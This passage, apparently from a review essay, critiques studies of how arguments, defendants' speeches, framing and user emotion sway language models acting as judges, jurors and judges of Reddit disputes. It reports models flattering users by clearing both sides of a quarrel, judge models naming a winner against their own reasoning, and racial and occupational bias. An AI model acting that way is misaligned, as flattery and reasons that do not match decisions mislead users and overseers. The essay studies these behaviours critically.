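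All 20 judges were persuadable to a statistically significant degree. The stronger advocate typically won between 58 and 71 percent of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63 and just over 90 percent of the time. The table converts the scores of six judges into win rates. The ranges cover two set-ups, one in which the advocates knew only the facts and the legal question, and one in which they also had a summary of the real lawyers' arguments.

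| Judge model | Stronger advocate's win rate, average of all pairings | Strongest against weakest advocate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, larger thinking budget | 60–61% | 66–67% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 60–61% | 68–72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 60–61% | 73–75% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking on | 66–67% | 82–83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, reasoning on | 69–70% | 84–85% |
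| DeepSeek-chat 3.1 | 69–70% | 90–91% |

GPT-5.1 is closely related to the model that always followed the law in the accident case. But in these disputes, where the law did not dictate an answer, GPT-5.1's rulings depended noticeably on who had written the arguments. This would be expected if the earlier results were partly due to how clear the law was to the models.

Some persuadability is desirable because a judge should respond to good arguments, but advocates should not win by style alone. In one of the two set-ups, advocates received a summary of the best points. If the weaker advocates had been losing because they missed those points, the summary should have helped them catch up. For most judges, however, the stronger advocates' average advantage hardly changed. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the larger thinking budget, persuadability was 0.103 in one set-up and 0.107 in the other. This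 suggests that how advocates presented their points mattered, though better presentation can mean tighter logic as well as warmer prose.

Suttle and Lillis warn that a judge model with a low score can look independent because it can't tell good arguments from bad ones, and rules at random or by the order in which it reads them. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had among the lowest scores, with the strongest advocate beating the weakest only 63 percent of the time in one set-up. The same doubt would apply to any model that seems immune to sympathy, though not to GPT-4o in the generals' appeal, where it clearly responded to the precedent.

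Suttle and Lillis did not vary how likeable the parties were, so their contest does not test sympathy directly. It does show how sympathy could influence a model through legal argument. In the generals' appeal, the sympathetic details were part of the record, and a model could dismiss them as irrelevant. A capable advocate would build the client's suffering into a legal argument, for instance by describing a widow's distress as proof that a contract term was unreasonable. A model that rejects a bare appeal to pity might well accept that argument.

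In the trials, Suttle and Lillis also noticed that a judge model occasionally named one party the winner after reasoning in favor of the other. This is a reason to evaluate models by their rulings instead of their explanations.

### Legal doctrine as a restraint

Engel and colleagues point out that lawyers will try to write submissions that sway an AI system in their favor. The researchers ask whether legal doctrine, the body of tests and precedents that a court has built up, could constrain a model that drafts decisions for a judge. Human judges know they will have to justify their rulings under that doctrine, and there is some evidence that this constrains them.

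Engel and colleagues gave seven models the facts of 13 European Court of Human Rights cases on freedom of assembly and asked them to predict whether the Court would find a violation and to justify the answer. Given only the facts, the models matched the Court in about 73 percent of their answers. Adding an outline of the Court's four-stage test raised this to 75 percent, a difference that chance could explain.

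Retrieval worked better. Accuracy rose to 80 percent when software searched the Court's own guide to its case law and added the most relevant passages to the prompt. It reached nearly 96 percent in the most elaborate version, in which GPT-5 first turned the retrieved material into an outline of the questions to answer and the precedents to consider, and the deciding model worked from that outline. GPT-4o went from 10 of the 13 cases correct to all 13. It can't have remembered the outcomes, because its knowledge ends before the Court decided the cases.

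The gains were uneven. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort fell from 11 correct cases out of 13 to 7 when given the retrieved passages alone, and got all 13 right only with the outline. Because adding legal materials to a prompt can make a model less accurate, it makes sense to test their effect on that model before relying on them.

These results don't show whether the models can be manipulated. Engel and colleagues measured how closely the models' outcomes and reasons matched the Court's, and how well the software retrieved and used the doctrine. The facts came from neutral summaries prepared by the Court's registry, and a model that agrees with the Court on neutral facts could still be easy to sway with slanted ones. To test this, one could rewrite a summary to make either the protesters or the police seem more likeable, and check whether the outline makes the models' answers shift less.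 The 13 cases would suit such a test because their outcomes are known.

### Courts that already use AI

Judges already use these tools. In *JudgeGPT*, Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2026) compare how courts in Brazil, China and the United States have adopted AI for core judicial work, case management and dealing with the public. A majority of US federal judges report using AI in some way, according to surveys Posner cited in his lecture. One appeals judge disclosed in a published opinion that he had asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, though the outcome of the case did not depend on the answer. Posner suspects that AI will decide disputes in private arbitration before it does so in court, and the American Arbitration Association has already developed a platform for AI arbitration.

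The largest trial took place in Pakistan. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in 118 courts to one of three groups. The first received an assistant, also called JudgeGPT, and training in using it. The second received the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the third took only the course. The assistant could look up Pakistani statutes and rulings, and the judges used it mainly to clarify legal concepts and help with drafting.

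Mehmood and colleagues measured how much judges used the tool, what they thought of it, how many cases their districts resolved, how often parties appealed and how well the judges wrote. Districts with more judges in the first group resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the estimated gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3 percent. Appeals fell slightly, and the judges' writing improved slightly.

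The trial's closest measure of sympathy is a check for bias in judges' language. Mehmood and colleagues found little sign that the assistant changed how favourably judges wrote about Muslims or either gender. But a judge can decide a case out of pity and still write a neutral opinion, as the generals' appeal showed. Appeal rates are no better as a measure, because a party who loses to a more likeable opponent may not know why.

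Even a perfectly formalist assistant might not make a court more formalist, because the judge still reads the file, meets the defendant, and can ask the assistant to draft whichever ruling the judge already prefers. Randomly assigning the assistant to judges would allow a direct test. If the court records include details such as a defendant's age, illness or dependent children, researchers could check whether those details shorten sentences as much among judges with the assistant as among those without it.

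## Language models playing jurors

Sympathy can influence a jury in more ways than it can influence an appeal court, because the facts are still in dispute and the defendant may speak. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) tests how a defendant's speech changes language models' verdicts. Twenty models played jurors in JuryBench, a set of 500 invented American criminal cases, and decided each case with and without the speech.

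### Two defendants, twelve jurors and a speech

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote the cases, which involve about 400 possible charges. Wu asked it for highly controversial cases in which the defendant could plead self-defence, duress, mistake or something similar, and conviction was only slightly more likely than acquittal. In one case, a woman's partner died of a single stab wound during a late-night argument in her apartment. Her fingerprints were on the knife, he had sent threatening texts, and a neighbour who saw the argument gave inconsistent descriptions of it.

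Each case has two possible defendants, one who fits a common stereotype and one who contradicts it, with the same events and evidence. For each defendant, GPT-5.4 wrote a speech of about 15 sentences asking the jury to acquit. The woman in the stabbing case says she feared for her child and her own life, is "sorry beyond words", and reacted when her partner came at her with a bottle.

GPT-5.4 also generated 12 juror profiles, with politics ranging from strongly conservative (−5) to strongly liberal (+5). A model playing one of these jurors reads the case and chooses either "not guilty" or one charge from a list. A practising lawyer reviewed the cases and speeches, had 67 cases rewritten, and scored every charge for severity. An acquittal scores 0, misdemeanours up to 5, felonies more than 5, and the gravest crimes 15.

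The statement effect is the severity of a juror's verdict without the speech minus the severity with it. A positive number means the speech helped the defendant. Suppose the lawyer scored murder at 13 and manslaughter at 9 (Wu does not print the scores). A juror who convicts the woman of murder without the speech and of manslaughter with it has a statement effect of 13 − 9 = 4. Another juror acquits her without the speech but convicts her of manslaughter after she admits to the stabbing, so the effect is 0 − 9 = −9. The average of the two effects is −2.5, although the jurors moved in opposite directions.

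Wu reports 432,000 decisions, which does not match this design. Twelve jurors, two defendants, two versions and 20 models give 960 decisions per case, or 480,000 over 500 cases. The reported figure is exactly 90 percent of that, which would fit 450 cases or 18 models, but Wu's results list all 20 models and describe averages over 500 cases. If the missing decisions were spread evenly, the averages would hardly change, but if they were mostly refusals by a few models, those models' results could be affected.

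### Most verdicts did not move

Depending on the model, 68 to 86 percent of verdicts stayed the same when the speech was added. Fifteen of the 20 models became harsher on average. The mean statement effect ranged from +0.55 for Gemini 3 Flash to −0.59 for Qwen3, both small on a 15-point scale. The table shows seven models, and its last column covers only the 25 cases that Wu also gave to people.

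| Model | Mean effect, all cases | Lighter verdict | Harsher verdict | Unchanged | Mean effect, 25 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.55 | 15.0% | 5.3% | 79.7% | +0.50 |
| GPT-5 Mini | +0.33 | 14.1% | 9.1% | 76.8% | +0.50 |
| Grok-4.3 | +0.31 | 18.7% | 12.2% | 69.1% | −0.31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.05 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 85.5% | −0.58 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.11 | 8.8% | 9.0% | 82.2% | −0.65 |
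| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.39 | 7.9% | 13.7% | 78.5% | −0.87 |
| Qwen3 | −0.59 | 11.2% | 18.9% | 69.9% | −0.92 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro counts as one of the harsher models even though the speech made slightly more of its verdicts lighter than harsher. The verdicts that became harsher must have shifted further than those that became lighter, as in the example of the two jurors.

The effect also depends heavily on the choice of cases. After the speech, Grok-4.3 was more lenient across the whole collection but harsher by the same amount on the 25 cases Wu picked for being common and easy to understand. I am therefore not confident about the direction of the effect for any model near the middle of the range.

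Wu did not report running identical prompts twice, so the rate of random changes is unknown, but such changes should go in both directions about equally often. GPT-5.5's split of 8.8 percent in one direction and 9.0 percent in the other could be entirely random. Claude Opus 4.6's split of 7.9 to 13.7 percent is much harder to explain by chance.

Wu compares the unchanged verdicts to the behaviour of human jurors, many of whom form an opinion early in a trial and then keep it. But a model in this experiment has no early opinion to keep, because it reads the case and the speech together in one prompt and has no record of the verdict it gave without the speech. A stable verdict here means that the speech made little difference to how the model read the whole case, as one would expect if most of the relevant information was in the evidence.

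### Emotion, remorse and a juror like the defendant

To find out which speeches helped, Wu fitted a regression for each model:

statement effect = α + β₁z(p) + β₂z(q) + β₃z(M)

p is the emotional force of the speech and q is the remorse in it. The lawyer rated both from 1 to 5. M is the match between juror and defendant, calculated by multiplying the defendant's political appeal by the juror's political score. GPT-5.4 scored each defendant's appeal from −5 (conservatives would warm to them) to +5 (liberals would), and a sociologist corrected 51 of the scores. A defendant at +4 has a match of +12 with a liberal juror at +3 and −16 with a conservative at −4. Wu rescaled each factor to a common spread, marked by z, so each β is the change in the statement effect, in severity points, when a factor rises by one standard deviation.

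Greater emotional force was associated with lighter verdicts in a modest majority of models. Remorse helped defendants in a sizeable minority of models, made no clear difference in half, and hurt them in Grok and a few GPT models, whose jurors tended to treat regret as an admission. Match was the strongest of the three factors, with a significant positive effect in most models and a significant negative effect in none. One GPT-5 Mini juror said "as a mother I feel deep compassion" and found the defendant's fear for her baby credible.

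This may be partly because Wu told every juror in the prompt that "your role background may affect your decision." A model that takes on a conservative profile and judges a conservative defendant more kindly is following that instruction. The speeches also give jurors more background to react to. One defendant mentions his thirty years in business and the taxes he has paid. A juror with opposite politics responds with a harsher verdict, complaining that the defendant dwelt on his "privileged status".

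The effect of match is also easier to detect statistically, because match varies between jurors on the same case. All 12 jurors hear the same speech, so its emotional force can only be compared with that of speeches in other cases, which differ in many other ways.

Even without a speech, the match effect appeared in nearly every model. Jurors favoured the stereotypical defendant when they shared that defendant's politics and the other defendant when they held opposing politics. (Conservative jurors were also harsher than liberal ones overall.) But the two defendants differ in more than identity. In one of the examples in Wu's prompt, a "successful, grumpy" white man becomes a "poor, empathetic" one, so jurors may be responding to temperament or wealth. Audits that change only identity avoid this problem.

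To test whether the factors reinforce one another, Wu also added their products to the regression, and concluded that emotion and remorse work best together and with a matching juror. The combination of emotion and remorse had a significant positive effect in eight of the 20 models, which gives some support to the first part of that conclusion. The three-way combination with a matching juror was not significant in any model. The products also overlap heavily with the factors that make them up. For GPT-4o Mini, the coefficient was +8.3 for match and −7.9 for the product of match and emotion, although the model's average statement effect was only −0.2. Such large, opposite coefficients usually mean that the factors' separate effects can't be estimated reliably.

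All the results are probably less statistically significant than reported, because Wu's regressions appear to treat each juror's answer as independent. The answers about match come from only 12 invented jurors, and a different 12 might have produced a stronger or weaker effect.

### What the speech adds besides feeling

Wu's average effects show that a speech can backfire, but they don't establish Wu's conclusion that emotional persuasion can. In most models, the more emotional speeches did slightly better than the less emotional ones, so something other than emotion probably caused the backfiring.

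Some speeches may lead to convictions because they contain admissions. In a bribery case, a Claude Haiku 4.5 juror convicted the defendant only when his speech was included, citing the financial evidence "and his own admission". A juror acts properly in convicting a defendant because he has just admitted an element of the crime. Speeches can also help defendants for equally good reasons. A Gemini 3 Flash juror changed its verdict to not guilty after a woman accused over a murder weapon said she was protecting her family from retaliation, which might support a defence of duress.

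Wu's instructions to the lawyer barred speeches from introducing decisive new facts, but this rule is hard to enforce. The printed summary of the stabbing case mentions threats and a scuffle but not the bottle described in the lawyer's speech. If the jurors believe there was a bottle, the case for self-defence is much stronger, whether or not they pity the defendant.

JuryBench compares the moving speech only with no speech at all, so it can't isolate the effect of emotion. That would require a second, flat speech with the same facts and admissions but no tears, appeals to motherhood or apologies. Comparing the two would work the same way as comparing plain and moving accounts of a defendant's childhood. The prompt that includes the speech also tells jurors to "especially consider" it, which would tend to increase the speech's influence, in whichever direction that was.

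I'm less worried that a model wrote the material, since every juror model read the same text. But GPT-5.4 wrote the cases, the speeches and the jurors, and was also one of the 20 models tested. The test therefore reflects GPT-5.4's assumptions about what sways a liberal or a conservative, which related models may share. One lawyer made all the ratings of emotion, remorse and severity.

Wu compared the models with only 12 people, all Americans without legal training. They chose a verdict in each of the 25 cases, read the speech, and chose again. Their verdicts became lighter 13 percent of the time and harsher 17 percent of the time, for a mean statement effect of −0.29. This is weak evidence for Wu's claim that people and models reason alike, because it amounts to about 40 lighter verdicts and 50 harsher ones out of 300 pairs of answers, and chance alone would give a split at least that uneven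 about a third of the time. The participants also remembered their first answer, unlike the models.

The human check can't test the match effect because nearly all 12 participants described themselves as politically moderate, so Wu left match out of the human regression. Wu adds that people reading a text-based survey easily overlook the defendant's background. If so, real people reading the same text would barely notice the factor that most influenced the simulated jurors.

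*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) argues that informal ways of validating simulated participants are useful for exploration but don't provide the statistical guarantees researchers usually need to confirm a hypothesis. As an alternative, it describes statistical calibration, which combines simulated answers with some human ones and adjusts for the differences between them. Calibrating JuryBench this way would require answers from many more than 12 people, including some with strong political views.

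### The dentist and the landscaper

An earlier study allows a better comparison with people, because it gave models a case that several hundred mock jurors had already decided. Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Jurors*, repeated an experiment by Fraser and colleagues about a man accused of sexual assault. The eight-page trial transcript has 24 versions. The defendant is Black or White and works as a dentist or a landscaper, one or five people accuse him, and the report to the authorities comes 5, 20 or 35 years after the alleged assault. GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each read every version 32 times, which gives 2,304 answers. Unlike Wu's jurors, they had no personal profiles. The human jurors were 752 university students, according to a Psychology Today commentary, *Can AI Jurors Perform Better than Humans?*

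| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Average rated probability of guilt | 58.8 | 63.6 |
| Guilty verdicts | 49% | 21% |
| Standard deviation of the ratings | 22 to 32, depending on version | Claude 2.7, GPT-4o 9.6, o1 11.8 |
| White rather than Black defendant | More guilty verdicts | More guilty verdicts (odds 1.58 times as high) |
| Dentist rather than landscaper | No robust effect | More guilty verdicts (odds 1.25 times as high) |
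| Five accusers rather than one | More guilty verdicts | More guilty verdicts (odds 18.2 times as high) |
| Report after 5 years rather than 35 | No robust effect | More guilty verdicts (odds 1.60 times as high) |

The models gave the defendant a higher probability of guilt than the students did, but convicted him less than half as often. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, the students' threshold for convicting was a probability of about 60 percent, and the models' was somewhere above 70 percent, which is closer to proof beyond reasonable doubt.

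The 21 percent conviction rate is an average across three models that behaved very differently. In Sun and colleagues' regressions, Claude's odds of convicting were only 1 or 2 percent of o1's, although they write that the three models did not differ significantly in how often they convicted. Claude almost never convicted, which implies that the two OpenAI models did so about 31 percent of the time. Claude also gave nearly the same ratings whatever it read, which may be the only reason they appear free of racial bias.

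Sun and colleagues describe defendants with five accusers as 18 times more likely to be found guilty than those with one, but this figure is a ratio of odds, like the one for the Georgia death sentences. Given the overall conviction rate, it corresponds to conviction rates of roughly 3 percent with one accuser and 39 percent with five, or about 12 times as many convictions. The odds ratio for race corresponds to conviction rates of roughly 18 percent for the Black defendant and 24 percent for the White one.

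They call the models' response to the number of accusers a bias and a logical fallacy, which seems too strong to me. Courts often exclude evidence of other offences because jurors may give it too much weight, but a man's guilt is more likely when five people independently accuse him. A long delay is also relevant, because it can weaken a witness's memory. Race and occupation, however, are not evidence of what he did. The models shared the students' racial bias and had a small bias about occupation that the students did not clearly show.

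The direction of the occupation bias depended on how the question was asked. When o1 saw both versions of the transcript side by side, it consistently rated the landscaper as more likely to be guilty. When the models read one version at a time, they were harsher on the dentist, and Sun and colleagues found no sign that o1 differed from the others in this. A lawyer who tested a model by asking it to compare the two defendants would therefore have been wrong about which one it judged more harshly when it read only one version.

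Sun and colleagues also tried to explain the race effect. Before giving a verdict, the models answered nine questions, such as whether the defendant was a typical sex offender and how ashamed they felt of his behaviour. Models that read about a White defendant gave slightly higher answers to both, and those answers partly accounted for the higher ratings of guilt. It's hard to know what a model's report of shame measures, and Sun and colleagues doubt the question captures what they intended. They also asked the models how worried they were about appearing racist, which could itself have affected the verdict. However, models in a pilot study without these questions also judged White defendants more harshly, so the questions can't have created the bias.

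The study used old models and only one trial, but it is good evidence that models' judgments can match people's on one feature of a case and differ on another. Even if a model's judgments match people's on the effect of race, it is risky to assume that they will also match on the effect of a sad story.

### Can a profile make a model a different person?

Lawyers who rehearse a case before simulated jurors need the profiles to work, and the evidence on this is discouraging. Harrington and Stillwell (2026), in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, had hundreds of people rate how incriminating four pieces of evidence were, on a scale from 0 to 10. They then gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 the demographic details of those same people and asked for ratings in their place. (When earlier versions had to invent their own jurors, one produced a 102-year-old who was a part-time marine biologist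 and part-time DJ, and another produced the lead character of the television comedy *The Office*.)

GPT-4.1's ratings were off by 2.52 points on average, Gemini's by 2.93 and Claude's by 3.36. Ignoring the profiles and guessing the average human rating every time would have been more accurate than all three models, with an average error of 2.03 points.

Claude also rated the evidence 2.34 points too low on average, and Gemini rated it 0.81 points too high. Some models did worse when they played people who were poor, less educated or from ethnic minorities. A defence lawyer who tested a sympathetic opening speech on jurors played by Claude might credit the speech for leniency that Claude would have shown without it. Comparing versions with and without the speech, as Wu did, removes a constant error like this, but not an error in how strongly jurors with a certain profile react to the speech.

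Harrington and Stillwell got better results from an open-source model that they trained further on the answers of real mock jurors.

### An AI jury in North Carolina

Real jurors also deliberate together, which neither Wu nor Sun and colleagues included. UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025) describes an October 2025 mock trial in which ChatGPT, Claude and Grok did so. Law students argued the case live, and the models received their words as text. The defendant was Henry Justus, a fictional Black 17-year-old at a mostly non-Black school. A younger white student testified that Justus had stood behind him with a menacing stare while another teenager demanded money. Justus denied moving towards him or knowing about the robbery.

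ChatGPT at first leaned towards conviction, Claude leaned towards acquittal, and Grok described itself as torn. After several rounds, all three voted to acquit, reasoning that standing nearby and looking intimidating did not prove a shared intent to rob. Joseph Kennedy, the law professor who designed the trial, had defended the teenager in the real case it was based on. The judge in that case quickly convicted the teenager, and an appeal failed.

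The contrast between the verdicts doesn't show that fear or racial prejudice led to one and cool reasoning to the other. The real judge heard different witnesses tell the story in person, while the models decided the students' version, and did so only once. Nobody changed Justus's race, his size or the victim's fear to see whether the verdict would change. The trial only illustrates how such a jury might work.

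The three models' convergence may also be unusual. In Ersoz (2026), *12 Angry AI Agents*, twelve models took on the personalities of the jurors in the film *12 Angry Men* and debated its murder case. In the film, a lone dissenter gradually wins over the other eleven, but 17 of the 18 runs ended without a unanimous verdict because the models rarely gave up their first position. Ersoz used more jurors and gave them strong personalities, either of which could explain the difference. If models seldom persuade each other, a juror moved by a defendant's story could block a conviction without persuading anyone else.

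At a discussion after the North Carolina trial, the law professor Eisha Jain pointed out that human jurors can acquit a defendant whom the evidence shows to be guilty if they think the case never belonged in a criminal court. Jain doubted that the models would realize they could do this. Katz and Zamir's experiments suggest that the models' instructions matter more than any inability, since models told to decide by justice readily set legal rules aside. However, American judges generally do not tell jurors about this power, and human juries have used it anyway, such as when conviction carried an automatic death sentence.

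## Everyday disputes retold from another angle

Most people who ask a language model who was in the wrong have quarrelled with someone such as a partner, parent or flatmate, and the model gets the story from one of the people involved. Researchers study such requests using posts from "Am I the Asshole" (AITA), a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers say who was at fault. Readers can blame the poster, the other person, everyone or no one, or ask for more information.

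Criminal law specifies which details may change a conviction, but no such rules exist for everyday disputes like a row over dirty dishes, so it is harder to call a changed verdict an error. Experimenters can still retell the same dispute in several ways and see whether a model's verdict depends on the events or on how they are described.

### Eleven rewrites

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 2,939 AITA posts from early 2025 and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each one in 11 ways. Three rewrites made trivial edits, such as adding a sentence about the weather. Six added a persuasive cue, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing". The other two changed what the researchers call the point of view. Four models then gave about 129,000 verdicts on the rewrites. A verdict counts as a flip if it differs from that model's most common verdict across three runs of the original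 post.

| Model | Trivial edits | Persuasive cues | Changed viewpoint | Noise floor (three runs not unanimous) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% | 13.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% | 8.3% |

The three-run floor is too high for a fair comparison, so the trivial edits may have an effect beyond noise. If only two verdicts were possible, a comparable floor for GPT-4.1 would be between 1.3 and 2.6 percent, well below its flip rate of 7.3 percent. So a remark about the weather probably changes a few of its verdicts.

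The two viewpoint rewrites had the largest effect, but they changed more than the viewpoint. AITA posts are already in the first person, so the first-person rewrite kept the narrator. It removed the forum's slang and replaced the usual closing question with "Am I at fault?" The models also chose from new labels, such as "At fault" in place of "You're the Asshole". These changes flipped 21.3 percent of verdicts. The third-person rewrite, which called the narrator "the main person" and also came with new labels, flipped 27.3 percent. The difference is only about six percentage points, so much of the effect may come from removing the forum's language and changing the labels. A better test of viewpoint would change "I" to "the main person" and keep the question and labels the same.

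Verdicts flipped more often on posts where a model's answers already varied between identical runs. The paper's abstract gives correlations of 0.37 to 0.71, and its main text gives 0.23 to 0.49. The lower figures are more reliable because that analysis used separate runs to measure uncertainty and to count flips.

Models changed their verdict most often when they had at first blamed no one, and this holds for both of the flip rates the paper gives for such posts, 30.2 and 54.0 percent. The second rate belongs to a set that is inconsistent with the overall flip rate of 12.4 percent. In that set, verdicts against the other person flip 8.9 percent of the time, and every other kind of verdict flips at least 29.8 percent of the time. Since 55.6 percent of the original verdicts blamed the other person, the overall rate would have to be at least 18 percent.

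### "I don't think I did anything wrong here"

In one post, the narrator has often seen their girlfriend of three years suffer severe anxiety after drinking caffeine. When she asks for an Earl Grey tea, the narrator asks if she is sure and tries to nudge her away from it, and she feels judged. Three of the four models blamed no one, and the fourth blamed the girlfriend.

One rewrite replaced the closing question, "Am I the asshole for questioning her decision??", with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." Three of the four models then switched from blaming no one to blaming the narrator, the opposite of what sycophancy would predict. Claude now described the narrator as "paternalistic".

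The tea dispute is an extreme case that van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose as an illustration. Across all the posts, protesting innocence raised the share of verdicts against the narrator alone by only 1.9 percentage points, though it was meant to lower that share. Reporting other people's disapproval, as in "Most people I talked to say I overreacted", moved verdicts towards blaming the narrator by 4.3 points, the largest shift from any of the persuasive cues.

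Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that models judge a narrator's credibility, believing self-criticism and distrusting self-defence. The rewrites allow another explanation, because they also removed signs of remorse and doubt. Gemini was told to remove anything that contradicted the new sentence, and in one post it cut the line "I felt bad for blowing up", so the narrator shows less remorse as well as more confidence. In the tea dispute, the narrator no longer asks for an opinion. Neither change makes the original act any worse, but the forum's question is about the person, and someone who shows no doubt may seem less considerate. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by adding the protest of innocence while keeping every expression of regret.

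### A verdict or some advice

In all these experiments the model had to pick a label. People who ask a chatbot about a quarrel seldom require one, so van Nuenen and Sachdeva also varied the prompt. They drew 1,200 texts, with equal numbers from each of the four fault verdicts GPT-4.1 had given. One new prompt asked for the explanation before the verdict. Another moved the same instructions into the system prompt, the background text that a developer gives a model before the user's message. A third gave the model only the post, and another language model then classified the free-form reply as one of the verdicts.

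On unaltered posts, asking for the explanation first changed 22.8 percent of verdicts, moving the instructions changed 22.5 percent, and removing the instructions changed 55 percent. The researchers conclude that the prompt matters more than the story, but they tested prompt changes on a balanced sample and story changes on the full collection. In half of the balanced sample, GPT-4.1 had blamed everyone or no one, and those verdicts change easily. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other person, and those rarely change. A figure of 22.8 percent in the balanced sample may therefore reflect a weaker influence than 24.3 percent in the full collection.

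Letting models reply freely has a clearer effect on how often they blame the narrator. They blamed the narrator alone 38.2 percent of the time when they had to give a verdict first, but 9.2 percent of the time when they could reply as they liked. Part of the difference is because 21 percent of the free replies to unaltered posts gave no verdict. But even if all of those replies had been critical of the narrator, the figure would have risen only to about 30 percent. Among the free replies that reversed the forced verdict on whether the narrator was to blame, 775 cleared the narrator and 100 blamed the narrator.

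The classifier's mistakes explain part of the fall. In a small sample, it labeled 40 percent of replies as having no verdict, while human raters put that figure at 15 to 19 percent. It agreed with the raters much better on whether a reply blamed the narrator at all, so the direction of the change is fairly reliable.

This resembles Katz and Zamir's finding that a model told to apply the law and a model told to do justice reach different results. Whether a model blames someone depends heavily on whether it is asked to. Advice that assigns no blame can be good, and may be all that someone who wants to patch things up needs, but most of these posters had asked directly whether they were in the wrong.

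The abstract and the main text also give different figures for how steady verdicts were across prompts, probably because they describe different sets of prompts. In the abstract, only 35.7 percent of verdicts matched across all three protocols, which fits the three new prompts, which include free advice. In the main text, 35.2 percent changed across the three prompts that demanded a verdict. An appendix supports this reading, since each model gave the same verdict under all three forced-verdict prompts on 59 to 68 percent of the texts.

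Letting a model reason at length before answering barely made its verdicts more consistent. Claude 3.7 gave matching verdicts under all three forced-verdict prompts 69.2 percent of the time with extended thinking and 67.8 percent without it. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 did so 61.3 percent of the time, compared with 58.6 percent for V3, which is built on the same base. OpenAI's o3-mini was far more consistent than GPT-4.1 (78.4 against 58.9 percent), but the two differ in much more than reasoning. All of these models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

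### Both sides of the same quarrel

When the narrator is also the user, a model may also be lenient because of sycophancy, the tendency to side with or flatter the person it is talking to. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 AITA posts in which Reddit readers had blamed the poster. On average, the models said the user was not at fault in 51 percent of cases.

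That could be flattery, or the models could have gentler standards than Reddit. To tell these apart, *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,591 posts whose writers Reddit readers had cleared. GPT-4o retold each conflict from the other person's side. Each model read the two versions separately and answered only "YTA" (you're the asshole) or "NTA" (not the asshole). According to the researchers, a model with consistent standards should blame one person and clear the other. On average, the 11 models cleared both people in 48 percent of pairs. The rate was 15 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22 percent for GPT-5, 40 percent for GPT-4o and 68 percent for the smallest Llama model.

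Part of that 48 percent may not be inconsistency. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry at a mother who went out for drinks without making dinner. In the mother's version, she went out for "a much-needed night" with her coworkers. A reader could reasonably think neither did anything terrible, and with only two labels, the way to say so is to answer "NTA" to both versions. "Much-needed" is also the sort of thing a real mother would write, and it slightly changes the case the model is judging.

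To test whether the user's identity matters, the researchers in the same paper rewrote the conflicts in the third person, so that the model was no longer talking to one of the parties. The rate at which models cleared both sides changed by at most five percentage points, from 40 to 35 percent for GPT-4o, from 68 to 64 for the small Llama model, and from 67 to 68 for a larger one. It should have dropped sharply if the models cleared both sides mainly to please the user. For these three models, the one-sided story and a general tendency not to assign blame seem to matter more than flattery of the user.

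More recent models still clear both sides. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) repeated the test in spring 2026 with 1,000 pairs. They reached each model through its API, which developers and most researchers use, and through the chat app that the public uses.

| Model | Cleared both sides through the API | Cleared both sides in the app |
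|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

For three of the four models, then, API tests understate how often the apps tell both sides of a dispute that they did nothing wrong. The difference is unlikely to be chance, because the researchers submitted every prompt three times in the apps and got the same result each time for 91 percent of the pairs. Companies add instructions to their apps, often to make them warmer, but the experiment can't show which addition made the difference. Klem and Peters suggest that DeepSeek's opposite pattern may reflect a Chinese emphasis on social harmony, but that seems doubtful because the same Chinese company runs both the app and the API.

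Models that reason at length may do better on this test. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a course project that audited the benchmark, found less moral sycophancy in DeepSeek R1. This does not conflict with van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results for the same model, which concern steadiness across prompts rather than sycophancy.

Cheng and Lee's team had 800 people each discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was set either to affirm the user or not to. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the affirming version rated themselves about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more. The affirming replies mentioned the other person less often, which may be one reason users felt less need to apologize.

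### A lonely user

A user's mood can also create sympathy, even when it is unrelated to the quarrel. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 AITA posts and seven models. The emotion was the user's own, not part of the story, unlike in experiments that add an emotional word to the description of an act.

The researchers first asked each model to comment on "the narrator's actions", as if the narrator were a stranger. They used five wordings of this request and took the majority judgment. They then sent the same post with no instruction, as if the user were describing their own life. GPT-4.1 coded each reply by whether it implied that the person had acted wrongly, and its coding agreed well with that of three human coders on a sample.

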